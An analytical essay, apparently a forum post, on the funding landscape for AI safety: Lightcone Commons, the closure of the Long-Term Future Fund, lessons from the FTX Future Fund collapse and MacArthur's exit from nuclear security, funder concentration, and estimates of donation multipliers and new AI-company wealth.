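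Lightcone Commons has some clear advantages over SFF's rounds. It lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't understand, while SFF expects every recommender to become familiar with every application. SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications, even after an early filter, and recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the whole job. That allows about nine minutes per application before any meetings or writing, though at least one recommender spent far longer.

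However, specialising can leave a proposal with only one reader, even if the platform has eight evaluators. In the model, the chance of wrongly rejecting that proposal is then back to 40%. Unusual proposals that fall outside every evaluator's speciality are most at risk.

Funders face a similar choice between saving time and thinking for themselves. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, suggests budgeting about 10 hours to choose evaluators to trust, or 50 to choose projects directly. Most busy donors will presumably choose evaluators. If many pick the same two or three, the platform could have dozens of funders but only a few independent opinions.

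Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders put through them, and the platform takes another 3%. If evaluators direct all of a $20 million round, they share $400,000. This is a sensible way to pay for work that people often do for free, but it rewards evaluators for persuading funders, so a contrarian who is right may earn less than someone who tells funders what they already believe. The total fee of 5% is worth paying if the platform finds even slightly better grants.

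The platform also has its own version of seed funding. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants, so that projects don't have to wait for the next round. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of the new money repays the budget. The project gets some of its money earlier, but its total is no higher than the round would have given it anyway. The round is designed to offset the seed grant completely so that the same money can go to another urgent project.

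If later rounds repay 60% of what a $100,000 budget pays out, the budget can eventually support $250,000 of early grants. The other 40% goes to projects that the rounds didn't want, and the funder should expect some of those. A funder who only supports projects that the round later approves provides speed but no independent judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own fast grants show a little of this disagreement. The fund reported in 2025 that they had paid out $0.59 million more than its final recommendations supported, compared with $34.33 million for the whole round.

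By mid-November the platform was also hosting another fund, sponsored by Ought. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications, which also enter the standard round. Ought had itself received $50,000 from LTFF in April 2019.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

LTFF was one of the main independent funders of small AI safety projects from 2017 until its managers closed it in 2026. They decided to oversee the distribution of up to three quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, where they planned to spend about $2 million. The rest would start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor under Lowe Lundin. If that $2 million was the full three quarters, LTFF had about $2.7 million left when it closed.

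One reason for the closure was the managers' limited time. LTFF relied on people who spent most of their week on research or running organisations and a little of it on grants, because their main jobs taught them what good work looked like. But hundreds of small grants also need somebody to read applications, check references and handle paperwork every day. The manager who announced the closure didn't think full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop the deep understanding that would improve the grants. Several managers also had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's on Lightcone Commons.

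Grantmakers' need for time conflicts with their need for independent knowledge of the field, and hiring more staff won't fully resolve this. A full-time grantmaker can process more applications but may come to learn about the field mainly from people who want money. A researcher who makes grants part-time has better independent knowledge but less time to apply it to grant decisions.

The fund's legal position also limited what it could fund. LTFF belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that was responsible for whatever the managers funded. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics could be legally complicated or embarrassing for CEA, and these included many of the grants that most excited the managers. The manager who announced the closure had come to consider only grants that CEA could comfortably handle. Moskovitz described the same problem as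 a donor in 2024, when he complained that people held him responsible for what his grantees did.

This had been a problem for years. In April 2019, when LTFF distributed $875,150, CEA declined to approve two other grants that the managers had recommended. One was $20,000 for work on preventing burnout, which didn't meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round. The other was $28,000 to give winners of mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky. The two grants were about 5% of the total the managers had recommended. Later, managers never proposed some projects because they expected trouble. This had a larger effect, but those projects wouldn't appear in a list of declined grants.

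Lightcone Commons avoids part of this problem by using a nonprofit for charitable grants and a company for other payments. Funders can also pay recipients directly. But Habryka reserves the right to refuse to handle a grant, and the law still restricts some grants, so a funder who wants to support something unusual may need legal advice as well as independent judgement.

LTFF's managers chose not to hand over its name and application form to new people, because they thought its reputation belonged to the people who had made its decisions. Donors who trusted Parikh's or Habryka's judgement had no reason yet to trust Lundin's. A donor can therefore pay to keep a fund open without preserving the independent judgement that made it useful, and a new fund may need to make grants for several years before anyone can tell whether its managers' judgement is good.

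## What happens when a main funder fails, withdraws or steers a field

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in an orderly way, with only a few million dollars left to hand over. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within days in November 2022, while many of its grantees were still waiting for money it had promised them.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the FTX Future Fund. It opened in February 2022 and hoped to give at least $100 million that year to projects that might improve humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. The fund reported that by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and that it expected to add about $25 million soon. AI safety briefly seemed to have a second main funder, and Moskovitz later wrote that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening".

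FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The $132 million is the total of the fund's funding decisions, so it doesn't show how much grantees had received before the bankruptcy.

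Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate try to recover payments from the two years before the bankruptcy if the company was insolvent when it made them and got nothing of similar value in return. This can include donations that a charity accepted in good faith and has already spent on salaries. In October 2023 the FTX estate asked a court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety about at least $6.5 million the center had received in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Effective Ventures, the group of charities that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

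*FTX examiner report*, a forum post about the bankruptcy, quotes a finding that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. That total covers donations from the whole FTX group, so it isn't a share of the $132 million. The post also says, from personal knowledge, that many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters asking for the money back. Until the estate's deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, someone who had spent a $40,000 grant on a year of research couldn't be sure they wouldn't have to repay it. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that claims already in court could continue after the deadline, as could claims against anyone who had agreed to extend it.

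*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited affected people and organisations in Open Philanthropy's focus areas to apply. Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 for individual grantees who needed to change their career plans. The full cost of the rescue was higher, because it listed grants to organisations separately. Open Philanthropy also looked for other donors who might give more than $250,000, and a small nonprofit called Nonlinear ran a second effort.

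But Open Philanthropy was also cutting back. Its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a pause on most new longtermist grants, with exceptions for urgent requests that seemed very likely to clear its bar. Open Philanthropy said it would honour its existing commitments and protect its core grantees from damaging disruption, but it expected to raise its bar because more projects were now competing for its money. Researchers who applied there after losing FTX grants therefore faced a likely wait and stricter selection. Another donor with cash available that month could have helped projects that Open Philanthropy liked but hadn't had time to assess.

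### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation funded research and advocacy on nuclear weapons for about four decades. Estimates of its share of the field's philanthropic money vary with the years and the definition used. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put it at 32%, or about $15 million of $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. MacArthur's own estimate was reportedly about 45%, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* gave nearly 60% for a single year. All three are below Coefficient Giving's 72% share of the listed AI safety money in 2025.

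In 2015 MacArthur set a goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. Its board later decided there was no longer "a line of sight" to that goal, according to Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. Personnel changes may also have mattered, since a new president was reviewing the foundation's priorities and the head of the nuclear programme had left in 2020 to run another funder, the Ploughshares Fund. Grantees can rely on a foundation for decades without realising that their funding depends on two or three people there.

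According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, MacArthur emailed its grantees in February 2021 to say it was withdrawing, and gave them about three years to prepare. It spent about $30 million on final grants during that time. Half of the roughly $26 million that its evaluators later examined went to ten "anchor" organisations as flexible support. The rest paid for bringing new people into the field, research that questioned nuclear deterrence, and work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power to slow climate change.

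Toma expected little change in total funding until after 2023. Longview was planning to give about $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of about $5 million once MacArthur's final grants ended. She still had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of talent.

Evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024 for the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Nearly half of the anchor organisations had found at least some money to replace MacArthur's. Most felt anxious but hopeful, a couple thought that they or the field were in crisis, and a couple were confident. MacArthur had just spent $5.5 million on bringing women and people of colour into the field, but a few grantees noticed that recent arrivals from these groups were the first to leave, because of limited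 funding and poor working conditions.

The evaluation was MacArthur's own, and its interviews stopped as the programme was ending, too early to test Toma's prediction. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) reported that support for research and new experts had dwindled. Carnegie and several other funders promised up to $10.2 million, initially over two years. That is about $5 million a year, the size of the gap Toma had predicted. But Carnegie and Longview were already funding the field, so some of the $10.2 million may not be new money.

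Organisations that had relied more on MacArthur suffered more. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that his group was stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was grateful for the three years' notice but called the exit disruptive. Toma was most worried about groups with few other large funders.

Some outside commentators thought donors shouldn't try to fill the gap MacArthur left, because it had withdrawn after years of weak results. But Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought it was unrealistic to expect the large changes MacArthur wanted within five to ten years. This disagreement matters to anyone replacing a lost funder, because a foundation that leaves after reviewing its grants may have learned something about them, whereas FTX's bankruptcy was no evidence against the projects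 it had supported. MacArthur's target was so ambitious, though, that missing it is only weak evidence against any particular grantee.

### Whether dependence changes what people study and say

A main funder that stays can still influence a field by paying for some topics and not others. MacArthur's evaluators counted 63 diversity policies and practices at the groups it had paid to bring in new people, and 33 of these had started during the final grants. In October 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York, by then the largest philanthropic funder left, announced seven grants, all on how technologies such as AI affect nuclear risks (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). A group that wanted to study an ordinary arms treaty had to look elsewhere for money.

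Most of this is normal grantmaking, and established researchers don't change direction easily. *The Elasticity of Science* (Kyle Myers, 2020) studied targeted funding from the US National Institutes of Health and found that it takes a lot of money to move a scientist even slightly away from their usual topics. A funder probably has more influence over newcomers who haven't chosen a topic. AI safety has many of them, and Coefficient Giving pays for much of their training.

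Influence over people's conclusions would be more worrying. The best-known complaint about this comes from malaria research. In February 2008 the New York Times reported on a memo by Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme. He wrote that the Gates Foundation's money had locked many leading malaria scientists into a "cartel". He argued that their funding was so closely linked that each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and that independent reviewers were getting hard to find. The foundation disagreed and said it encouraged outside review.

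Kochi also objected to pressure from Gates-backed scientists to recommend a preventive drug treatment for infants. The World Health Organization recommended it in 2010, after further review, so the scientists may have been right about the treatment, but that would not invalidate his point about reviewers.

AI safety could easily have the same problem. If 72% of researchers depended on Coefficient Giving, the same as its share of the money in 2025, and a journal picked two reviewers at random, the chance that both depended on it would be 0.72², or 52%. A funder's share of the money doesn't exactly measure how many researchers depend on it, and two people with the same funder can disagree strongly. Still, an editor who wanted a reviewer with no tie to Coefficient Giving would have a much smaller pool to choose from.

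In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined how funding affects intellectual freedom in nuclear policy research. Drawing on interviews with think tank staff and grant managers, they described outright censorship, self-censorship and a subtler filtering of perspectives. Their main concern was funding from governments and companies with a stake in nuclear weapons. A foundation usually has less to gain from a particular answer, but that may not reassure a grantee who fears losing half their budget.

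The most direct evidence from AI safety is Oliver Habryka's account in the 2024 forum discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawals. He wrote that he had worked for years on projects to diversify funding, most notably the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and had discouraged him several times. He considered Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised funding had become.

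Habryka wanted Open Philanthropy to cover Lightspeed's development and running costs so that the platform could attract donors other than Tallinn. He wrote that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy's staff told him they weren't interested in funding any of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. Most of the discouragement came in casual conversations with staff and people close to them. Another commenter thought Tallinn was the natural person to pay for a platform that distributed his money, and that Open Philanthropy's support would have made the platform less independent. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's decision wasn't crazy.

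Moskovitz didn't confirm the details, but he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka. He agreed that the field had recently lost "valuable time and energy", and accepted a good deal of the responsibility. He didn't work in Open Philanthropy's office, so he relied on Habryka's account of how its staff felt. Based on that account, he accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions, which he hadn't intended and would try to reduce.

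By then Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone, so he had less to lose by speaking openly than most grantees did. One person in the discussion had never seen anyone except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Another, writing from a grantee's point of view, had heard a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise. Self-censorship would produce this difference, but people also complain in private about employers and landlords they aren't afraid of. An anonymous survey of current grantees could help to distinguish self-censorship from ordinary private complaining, especially if it asked what they had decided not to publish or apply for.

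### What a second funder is worth as insurance

A second funder can reduce the damage when the main one leaves. Suppose:

- *p* is the chance each year that the main funder leaves.
- *L* is the value of the work that would be lost if nobody else were ready.
- *s* is the fraction of that loss that the second funder would prevent.

The insurance is then worth *p* × *s* × *L* a year.

The history of nuclear funding gives a rough idea of *p*. MacArthur set up its international security programme in 1984 and left the nuclear field about 40 years later. One exit in 40 years would be a rate of about 2.5% a year. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, a net loss of about 10% a year. But that count includes small funders, and the Cold War ended during the decade. *Research project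 idea*, a proposal for studying such exits, lists eight large foundations that apparently had left or reduced their nuclear work, or soon would.

For an example, assume that *p* is 5%. Assume also that *L* is $500 million, about half of what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in 2026, because some teams would break up before they found new money. *L* is measured in what the main funder's marginal dollars would buy. If the second funder could prevent 20% of the loss, the insurance would be worth 0.05 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $5 million a year. All three inputs are guesses, and the result changes a lot with them:

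| Yearly chance of leaving (*p*) | *s* = 10% | *s* = 20% | *s* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1.25M | $2.5M | $5M |
| 5% | $2.5M | $5M | $10M |
| 10% | $5M | $10M | $20M |

The second funder would also have to spend money in the crisis. If saving $100 million worth of work takes $40 million in emergency grants, and that $40 million would otherwise have done an ordinary amount of good, the net gain is $60 million, which makes the insurance worth $3 million a year.

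If the second funder gives $100 million a year, insurance adds only 3 to 5 cents of value per dollar, or 0.03 to 0.05 to its multiplier. A donor hoping for a multiplier between 2 and 5 needs another reason to expect one.

But the benefit comes from being ready, which can cost far less than $100 million a year. Two or three people could keep track of the most important teams and which ones would run out of money first. If they cost $1 million a year, the $3 million benefit would exceed the cost. Keeping $40 million in reserve is more expensive. If a grant loses 10% of its value with each year of delay and the reserve earns 4%, holding the money costs about $2.4 million a year, which brings the total to about $3.4 million, more than the benefit.

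A donor who is years from spending their fortune can provide this insurance cheaply because they already have a reserve. A pooled fund that pays out everything it raises provides hardly any, however independent its managers are.

The main funder can reduce the loss, *L*, by giving notice before it leaves. If three years' warning and a set of exit grants cut the loss from $500 million to $200 million, the value of the second funder's insurance falls from $5 million to $2 million a year, before subtracting the cost of emergency grants. MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should plan the end of a programme from the start and tell grantees about it clearly. Multi-year grants provide some of the same protection without anyone having to predict an exit, but neither they nor advance notice helps much if the funder goes bankrupt.

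### The case for one large funder

Tierney's group didn't have to apply to MacArthur every year as long as its work was on track, which saved time and made planning easier. Toma argues that large, flexible, multi-year grants let organisations attract good people and take risks in a way that small, restricted grants don't.

Suppose an organisation gets all its money from a single three-year grant, and the application takes its director two weeks. If ten funders instead each give a tenth of the money for one year at a time, and each application still takes two weeks, the director will spend 60 weeks on applications over the three years. Each funder also has to investigate the organisation. They could share the work, as the Carnegie consortium does by passing proposals to all its members and letting each decide what to fund. But if they share too much of it, they will make the same mistakes.

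Persbo and Seyle blame some of the nuclear field's weakness on fragmented funding, which left organisations competing for limited money instead of expanding their influence. The field's funding was also shrinking, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage came from having many funders and how much from having too little money.

New funders can also make expensive mistakes that affect everyone else. One commenter in the 2024 discussion thought that FTX's money had gone quickly to projects that looked bad, and that this had also hurt Open Philanthropy's reputation. The FTX Future Fund was the kind of second funder that people who worried about concentrated funding had hoped for. Organisations that hired staff because of its promises were more exposed when it collapsed than if they had stayed small.

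Having two main funders instead of one makes a disruption more likely but usually smaller. Suppose a single funder supplies all the money and has a 5% chance of leaving each year. If two funders each supply half and leave independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly one leaves is 9.5%, and the chance that both leave is 0.25%. The expected loss is 5% of the money in either case. So if losing half the money does half as much damage as losing all of it, the expected damage is also the same.

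Splitting the money between two funders reduces the expected damage if damage grows faster than the loss, for example because organisations can cope with a small cut but have to close after a large one. If losing half the money does only a quarter as much damage as losing all of it, having two funders cuts the expected damage from 5% of the worst case to about 2.6%. MacArthur's former grantees partly fit this pattern, since the groups with other large supporters seemed better able to adjust.

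Concentrated funding can also keep a weak organisation from either growing or closing. Toma describes funders who are a favourite group's only source of money and keep it on "philanthropic life-support" for years without giving it enough to succeed. If the group had several funders, one might decide to expand it, or they might all conclude that it should close.

### Whether AI wealth spreads the risk

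Having both Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried as donors gave AI safety less protection in 2022 than it might have seemed to. Their fortunes came from different kinds of company, but Meta, the source of much of Moskovitz's wealth, lost about two thirds of its market value in the year before FTX failed.

This problem may recur with the new donors of 2026, because a fall in AI shares could make the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's employees and Good Ventures poorer in the same month.

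The new donors could still protect the field if Good Ventures left for a reason other than a crash in AI shares. Suppose that, of the 5% yearly chance in the example, 2 percentage points come from such a crash and 3 from everything else, such as a change of priorities or a legal problem. A second funder whose wealth is all in AI shares would be ready to step in in only three fifths of cases, so the insurance it provides would be worth $3 million a year instead of $5 million. If a crash accounted for 4 of the 5 points, the insurance would be worth only $1 million a year.

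A crash in AI shares might also reduce the need for safety work. If shares fell because progress had stalled, the most dangerous systems might arrive later and *L* would be smaller. Donors with AI shares would then have more money when AI was advancing quickly and less when it wasn't, which roughly matches when the money is needed. But shares can also fall because competition has made AI cheap, or because companies have spent too much on data centres. The internet kept spreading after technology shares crashed in 2000, and AI could likewise keep improving while the people paying for safety work lost most of their money.

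Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies offer less protection against steering. Employees of rival companies may disagree about research, but many of them would lose money if governments stopped companies from training larger models. A group that argues for such a ban wouldn't become much more independent by replacing one donor with 50 of these employees. The same 50 donors would seem more diverse to a group that builds tools for detecting deception in AI systems, since its work doesn't obviously threaten the value of their shares.

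Donors can reduce the financial risk by selling their AI shares. Someone who sells $50 million of them this year and puts the money into a diversified charitable account can still pay for grants after a crash. If the donor only pledges to give the shares later, a grantee that hires ten people on the strength of that pledge is taking the same kind of risk that some FTX grantees took, because much of Bankman-Fried's fortune was in FTX itself and in tokens tied to it.

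## How large the multiplier is, and what new money does to it

In the example above, being ready to replace a lost funder added only 3 to 5 cents of value to each dollar. Coefficient Giving claims a much larger effect for the outside donors it advises, typically a multiplier of 2 to 5.

### What the estimate compares

The claim compares grants that Coefficient Giving's staff pick for outside donors with the least cost-effective AI safety grants that Good Ventures still makes, not its typical ones. It doesn't cover donors who choose grants for themselves.

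Coefficient Giving makes the offer to people who give at least $250,000 a year. That threshold looks reasonable given what else its staff could do with their time. In 2026 it expected a newly hired AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $130,000 per working day. A donor at the threshold gives about as much in a year as a new grantmaker was expected to move in two working days.

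The article doesn't show how Coefficient Giving arrived at the range. The 2 and 5 may be the multipliers for the worst and best grants on a typical list, or the limits of one uncertain average. Readers also can't tell whether the range includes matching money from Good Ventures, or whether it applies to a project's first dollar or its last. A donor who receives a list of recommendations should ask which dollar the estimate applies to, because a project can be five times as good as the margin for its first $100,000 and ordinary by its second million.

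Coefficient Giving was looking for donors when it published the estimate, so it had a reason to err on the high side. But nobody else is in a better position to make one, because its staff know which grants Good Ventures rejected or nearly rejected, and why. They also offer to connect donors with the pooled funds run by Longview and AISTOF, which they probably wouldn't do if they only wanted more clients.

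Even a careful adviser will tend to overrate what it recommends, because a high score can come from a lucky error as well as from merit. Suppose half of the variation in staff's scores is error (on a logarithmic scale), and the typical candidate is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant. The best guess for the true value of a project that scores 5 is then √5, or about 2.2, and for one that scores 2 it is about 1.4. Coefficient Giving may already correct for this, and a donor could also ask whether it does.

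### Which of the four reasons can raise the ratio

The fourth reason in the article, that AI safety is short of money, doesn't support a ratio above 1. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate risk in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as on AI safety in 2024. If this means that good AI safety projects lack money, Good Ventures' marginal dollar also buys something very good. A shortage across the whole field makes every donor's money more valuable, so it doesn't give outside donors an advantage over Good Ventures.

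The third reason, correcting blind spots, can't add much to this estimate either, because Coefficient Giving can't recommend a project whose merit it has failed to notice.

That leaves work that Good Ventures passes over and groups that need a wider mix of funders. In the earlier formula, (1 + *r*)*v* − *r*, *v* is the value of a dollar at the project relative to Good Ventures' marginal dollar, and *r* is the change in Good Ventures' grant for each outside dollar. Solving for *v* shows how good the project has to be.

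| Good Ventures' response to an outside dollar | *r* | *v* needed for a multiplier of 2 | *v* needed for a multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 50 cents less | −0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Doesn't change its grant | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Gives 50 cents more | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Gives $1 more | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

A multiplier of 2 is easy to believe. Todd's guess of 1.5 to 3 for groups that Good Ventures wouldn't fully fund includes 2 without counting any matching money. A project only 1.5 times as good as the margin would also reach 2 if a 50% limit were all that held Good Ventures back. A multiplier of 5 needs either a project five times as good as the margin that Good Ventures won't support, which is well above Todd's guess, or one three times as good that Good Ventures would fund further if not for the limit. Some projects like that probably exist, but the more than 20 donors Coefficient Giving advises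 on AI safety could fill the gaps quickly.

Counting the same gain twice makes it easier to reach a multiplier of 5. If Good Ventures refuses to fund a group, an outside gift to that group can't free up any of Good Ventures' money, so a donor can't claim credit for both a neglected project and an implicit match. For example, Coefficient Giving mentions conservative policy groups both as work that may not suit Good Ventures and as groups that benefit from recognisably conservative funders. If Good Ventures stays away because its name would put off a group's audience, both points describe the same gain.

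Matching money is also easy to overcount, because Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have done some good elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches. At a group with a 50% limit, a formal match can't add to the implicit one, since the limit allows only one dollar from Good Ventures for each outside dollar.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI staff gave several reasons why a group they rated highly might still need money:

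- The group wants other funders, whose money is scarcer.
- The group could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- The group found a use for more money soon after its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- The group is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

An outside donation can create a match when a group needs other funders, while work below the funding bar has a multiplier of less than 1. If a group is only waiting for attention, Good Ventures will probably fund it eventually, so an outside donor mostly gets it the money sooner. Suppose a project does 2 units of good per dollar if funded now, but 1.4 if it has to wait. A donor who gives a dollar now adds 0.6 units, and the dollar Good Ventures saves does 1 unit of good elsewhere, so the multiplier is 1.6.

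### The 2021 argument about small donations

Effective altruists had a similar argument in 2021, when Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes and were giving away roughly 1% of it a year. Todd wrote an article encouraging small donors to keep giving. A critic on the movement's forum replied that people should assume the best opportunities already had enough money. The critic asked why anyone would think a project was good if Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it, or why it would need more money if Open Philanthropy had.

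Todd answered with an invented example. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100 and the next $100 billion does 10. Donors with $10 billion can pay for everything in the first tier and most of the second. Their average dollar does 190 units of good and their marginal dollar does 100. If small donors then add $1 million, that money also does 100 units of good per dollar.

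But if a second very rich donor brings $10 billion instead, that money does an average of only 19 units of good per dollar, and the good done by the marginal dollar falls to 10 units. A small donor who gives after that does a tenth as much good as before, but their multiplier is still 1 because each of their dollars does as much good as the large donors' marginal dollar. Todd was mainly defending the value of small gifts, which didn't require him to claim they had any leverage.

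He agreed with the critic that small donors could sometimes beat Open Philanthropy's bar, for example by funding someone whose ability they knew firsthand. But he didn't think projects with a risk of bad publicity were an important category. Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 suggest he was wrong about that. Open Philanthropy was also deliberately not funding some groups in full, to avoid making them dependent or to help them pass the public support test, and another reader suggested topping those groups up. Coefficient Giving itself made a similar argument four years later.

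The critic's best point was about money that a large funder saves. If the funder is short of staff rather than money, the saved dollar may sit in an account instead of paying for another grant. The formula can include this if *u* is the value of a saved dollar compared with the funder's marginal dollar today:

**multiplier = (1 + *r*)*v* − *ru***

A fully offset gift is then worth *u* instead of 1. If the funder spends the saved dollar a year later and it loses 10% of its value, the multiplier is 0.9. Matching becomes slightly more useful, because the funder would otherwise have spent the matching dollar later too. With a one-for-one match and a *v* of 2, the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.1.

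Small donors now have a harder choice. They don't qualify for Coefficient Giving's advice, and the Long-Term Future Fund, where Todd said in 2021 that he would donate, has closed. Programmes such as BlueDot Impact's rapid grants probably also leave fewer promising newcomers for small donors to find.

Small donors still have an advantage where the number of donors matters, as with political candidates and charities that need broad public support. Personal knowledge also helps, because somebody who has watched a colleague work for three years may know more about them than a grantmaker can learn from an application. For most other small gifts, it is sensible to expect a multiplier of about 1. As Todd pointed out, these gifts can still be a good use of money if the marginal grant is very good.

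### The new fortunes

Bankman-Fried was the second very rich donor in 2021. The new money in 2026 comes from AI companies, and much of it is still in shares.

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that the foundation hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the next year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

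AI safety came late in that order. In April the foundation announced $100 million for life sciences. It then launched its programme on jobs, committing $250 million to it in May, according to La Nación. After that, Wojciech Zaremba set out his plans for the AI resilience programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*. In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits.

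AI resilience covers the safety of AI models, biosecurity, and the effects of AI on children. If the foundation divided the $250 million that Manifund forecasts equally among the three, only about $83 million would go to model safety.

Anthropic's shares could be worth much more to the field. The company's initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026 raised a record $81 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) valued at $112 billion based on the IPO price of $83 a share. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* repeated TechCrunch's estimates for the rest of the potential giving, with the company's fund valued at about $95 a share.

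| Source of money | Estimated value | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112B | Voluntary |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80B | The company owns the fund |
| Company match for employees' gifts | $53B | Employees must give first |
| Employees' pledges | $23B | Many employees can't yet sell or donate most of their shares |

These amounts could shrink a lot. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) stresses that Anthropic's giving will be limited by its share price, and as the title suggests, the founders can change their minds. The fund still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund could also grow, because the board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by 50%.

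None of this money is set aside for AI safety. Anthropic does most of its safety research in-house. Its main example of how the fund could be used is helping workers who lose out because of AI, perhaps through direct payments. At least one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Employees may be more interested in AI safety, since TechCrunch's interviews suggested that their money would probably go to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety research. If a tenth of their pledges and the company's match went to AI safety over ten years, the field would get $760 million a year, about three quarters of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

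Anthropic gives $3 for each $1 from longer-serving employees and $1 for each $1 from newer ones. This match can create far more leverage than one from Good Ventures, because the matching shares would otherwise have stayed with Anthropic's owners. If an employee who qualifies for the higher rate gives $1 to a project that is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, and the match goes to the same project, the multiplier is 4. Once an employee has made a binding pledge, though, Anthropic will give the match anyway, so choosing a better charity gives a multiplier of only *v* on each dollar.

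Some new wealth has already reached the field through Longview, which directed over twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024. The running total on its website then rose by $177 million in half a year, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Manifund later forecast $200 million for all of 2026, which would leave only $23 million for the second half. That forecast may be too low, unless the two figures count different grants.

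### Too few grantmakers and founders

Coefficient Giving's AI staff think people are now scarcer than money. They said in 2026 that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few advisers could find and check projects for them. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it planned to, and for each grantmaker it doesn't hire, it expects the money that person would have granted to go unspent for another year.

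In the summer of 2026, the funders on Manifund's list had about 110 full-time staff working on AI safety, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. Manifund expects the field to add $1.28 billion between 2025 and 2026. Moving that money would take about 43 more grantmakers if each handled $30 million a year, or 13 if each handled $100 million, which Coefficient Giving considers plausible.

Founders may be harder to find. Coefficient Giving says it gets no promising applications for most of the work it would like to fund, such as software to stop thieves from copying AI models or technology to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. Recruiting a founder takes staff much longer than assessing an application, so a fund that wants new organisations needs more staff for each dollar it gives.

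An occasional recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) didn't see how the shortage could be so severe. He named five groups, including METR and MATS, that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use. SFF hires people for a month or two and uses their advice to direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

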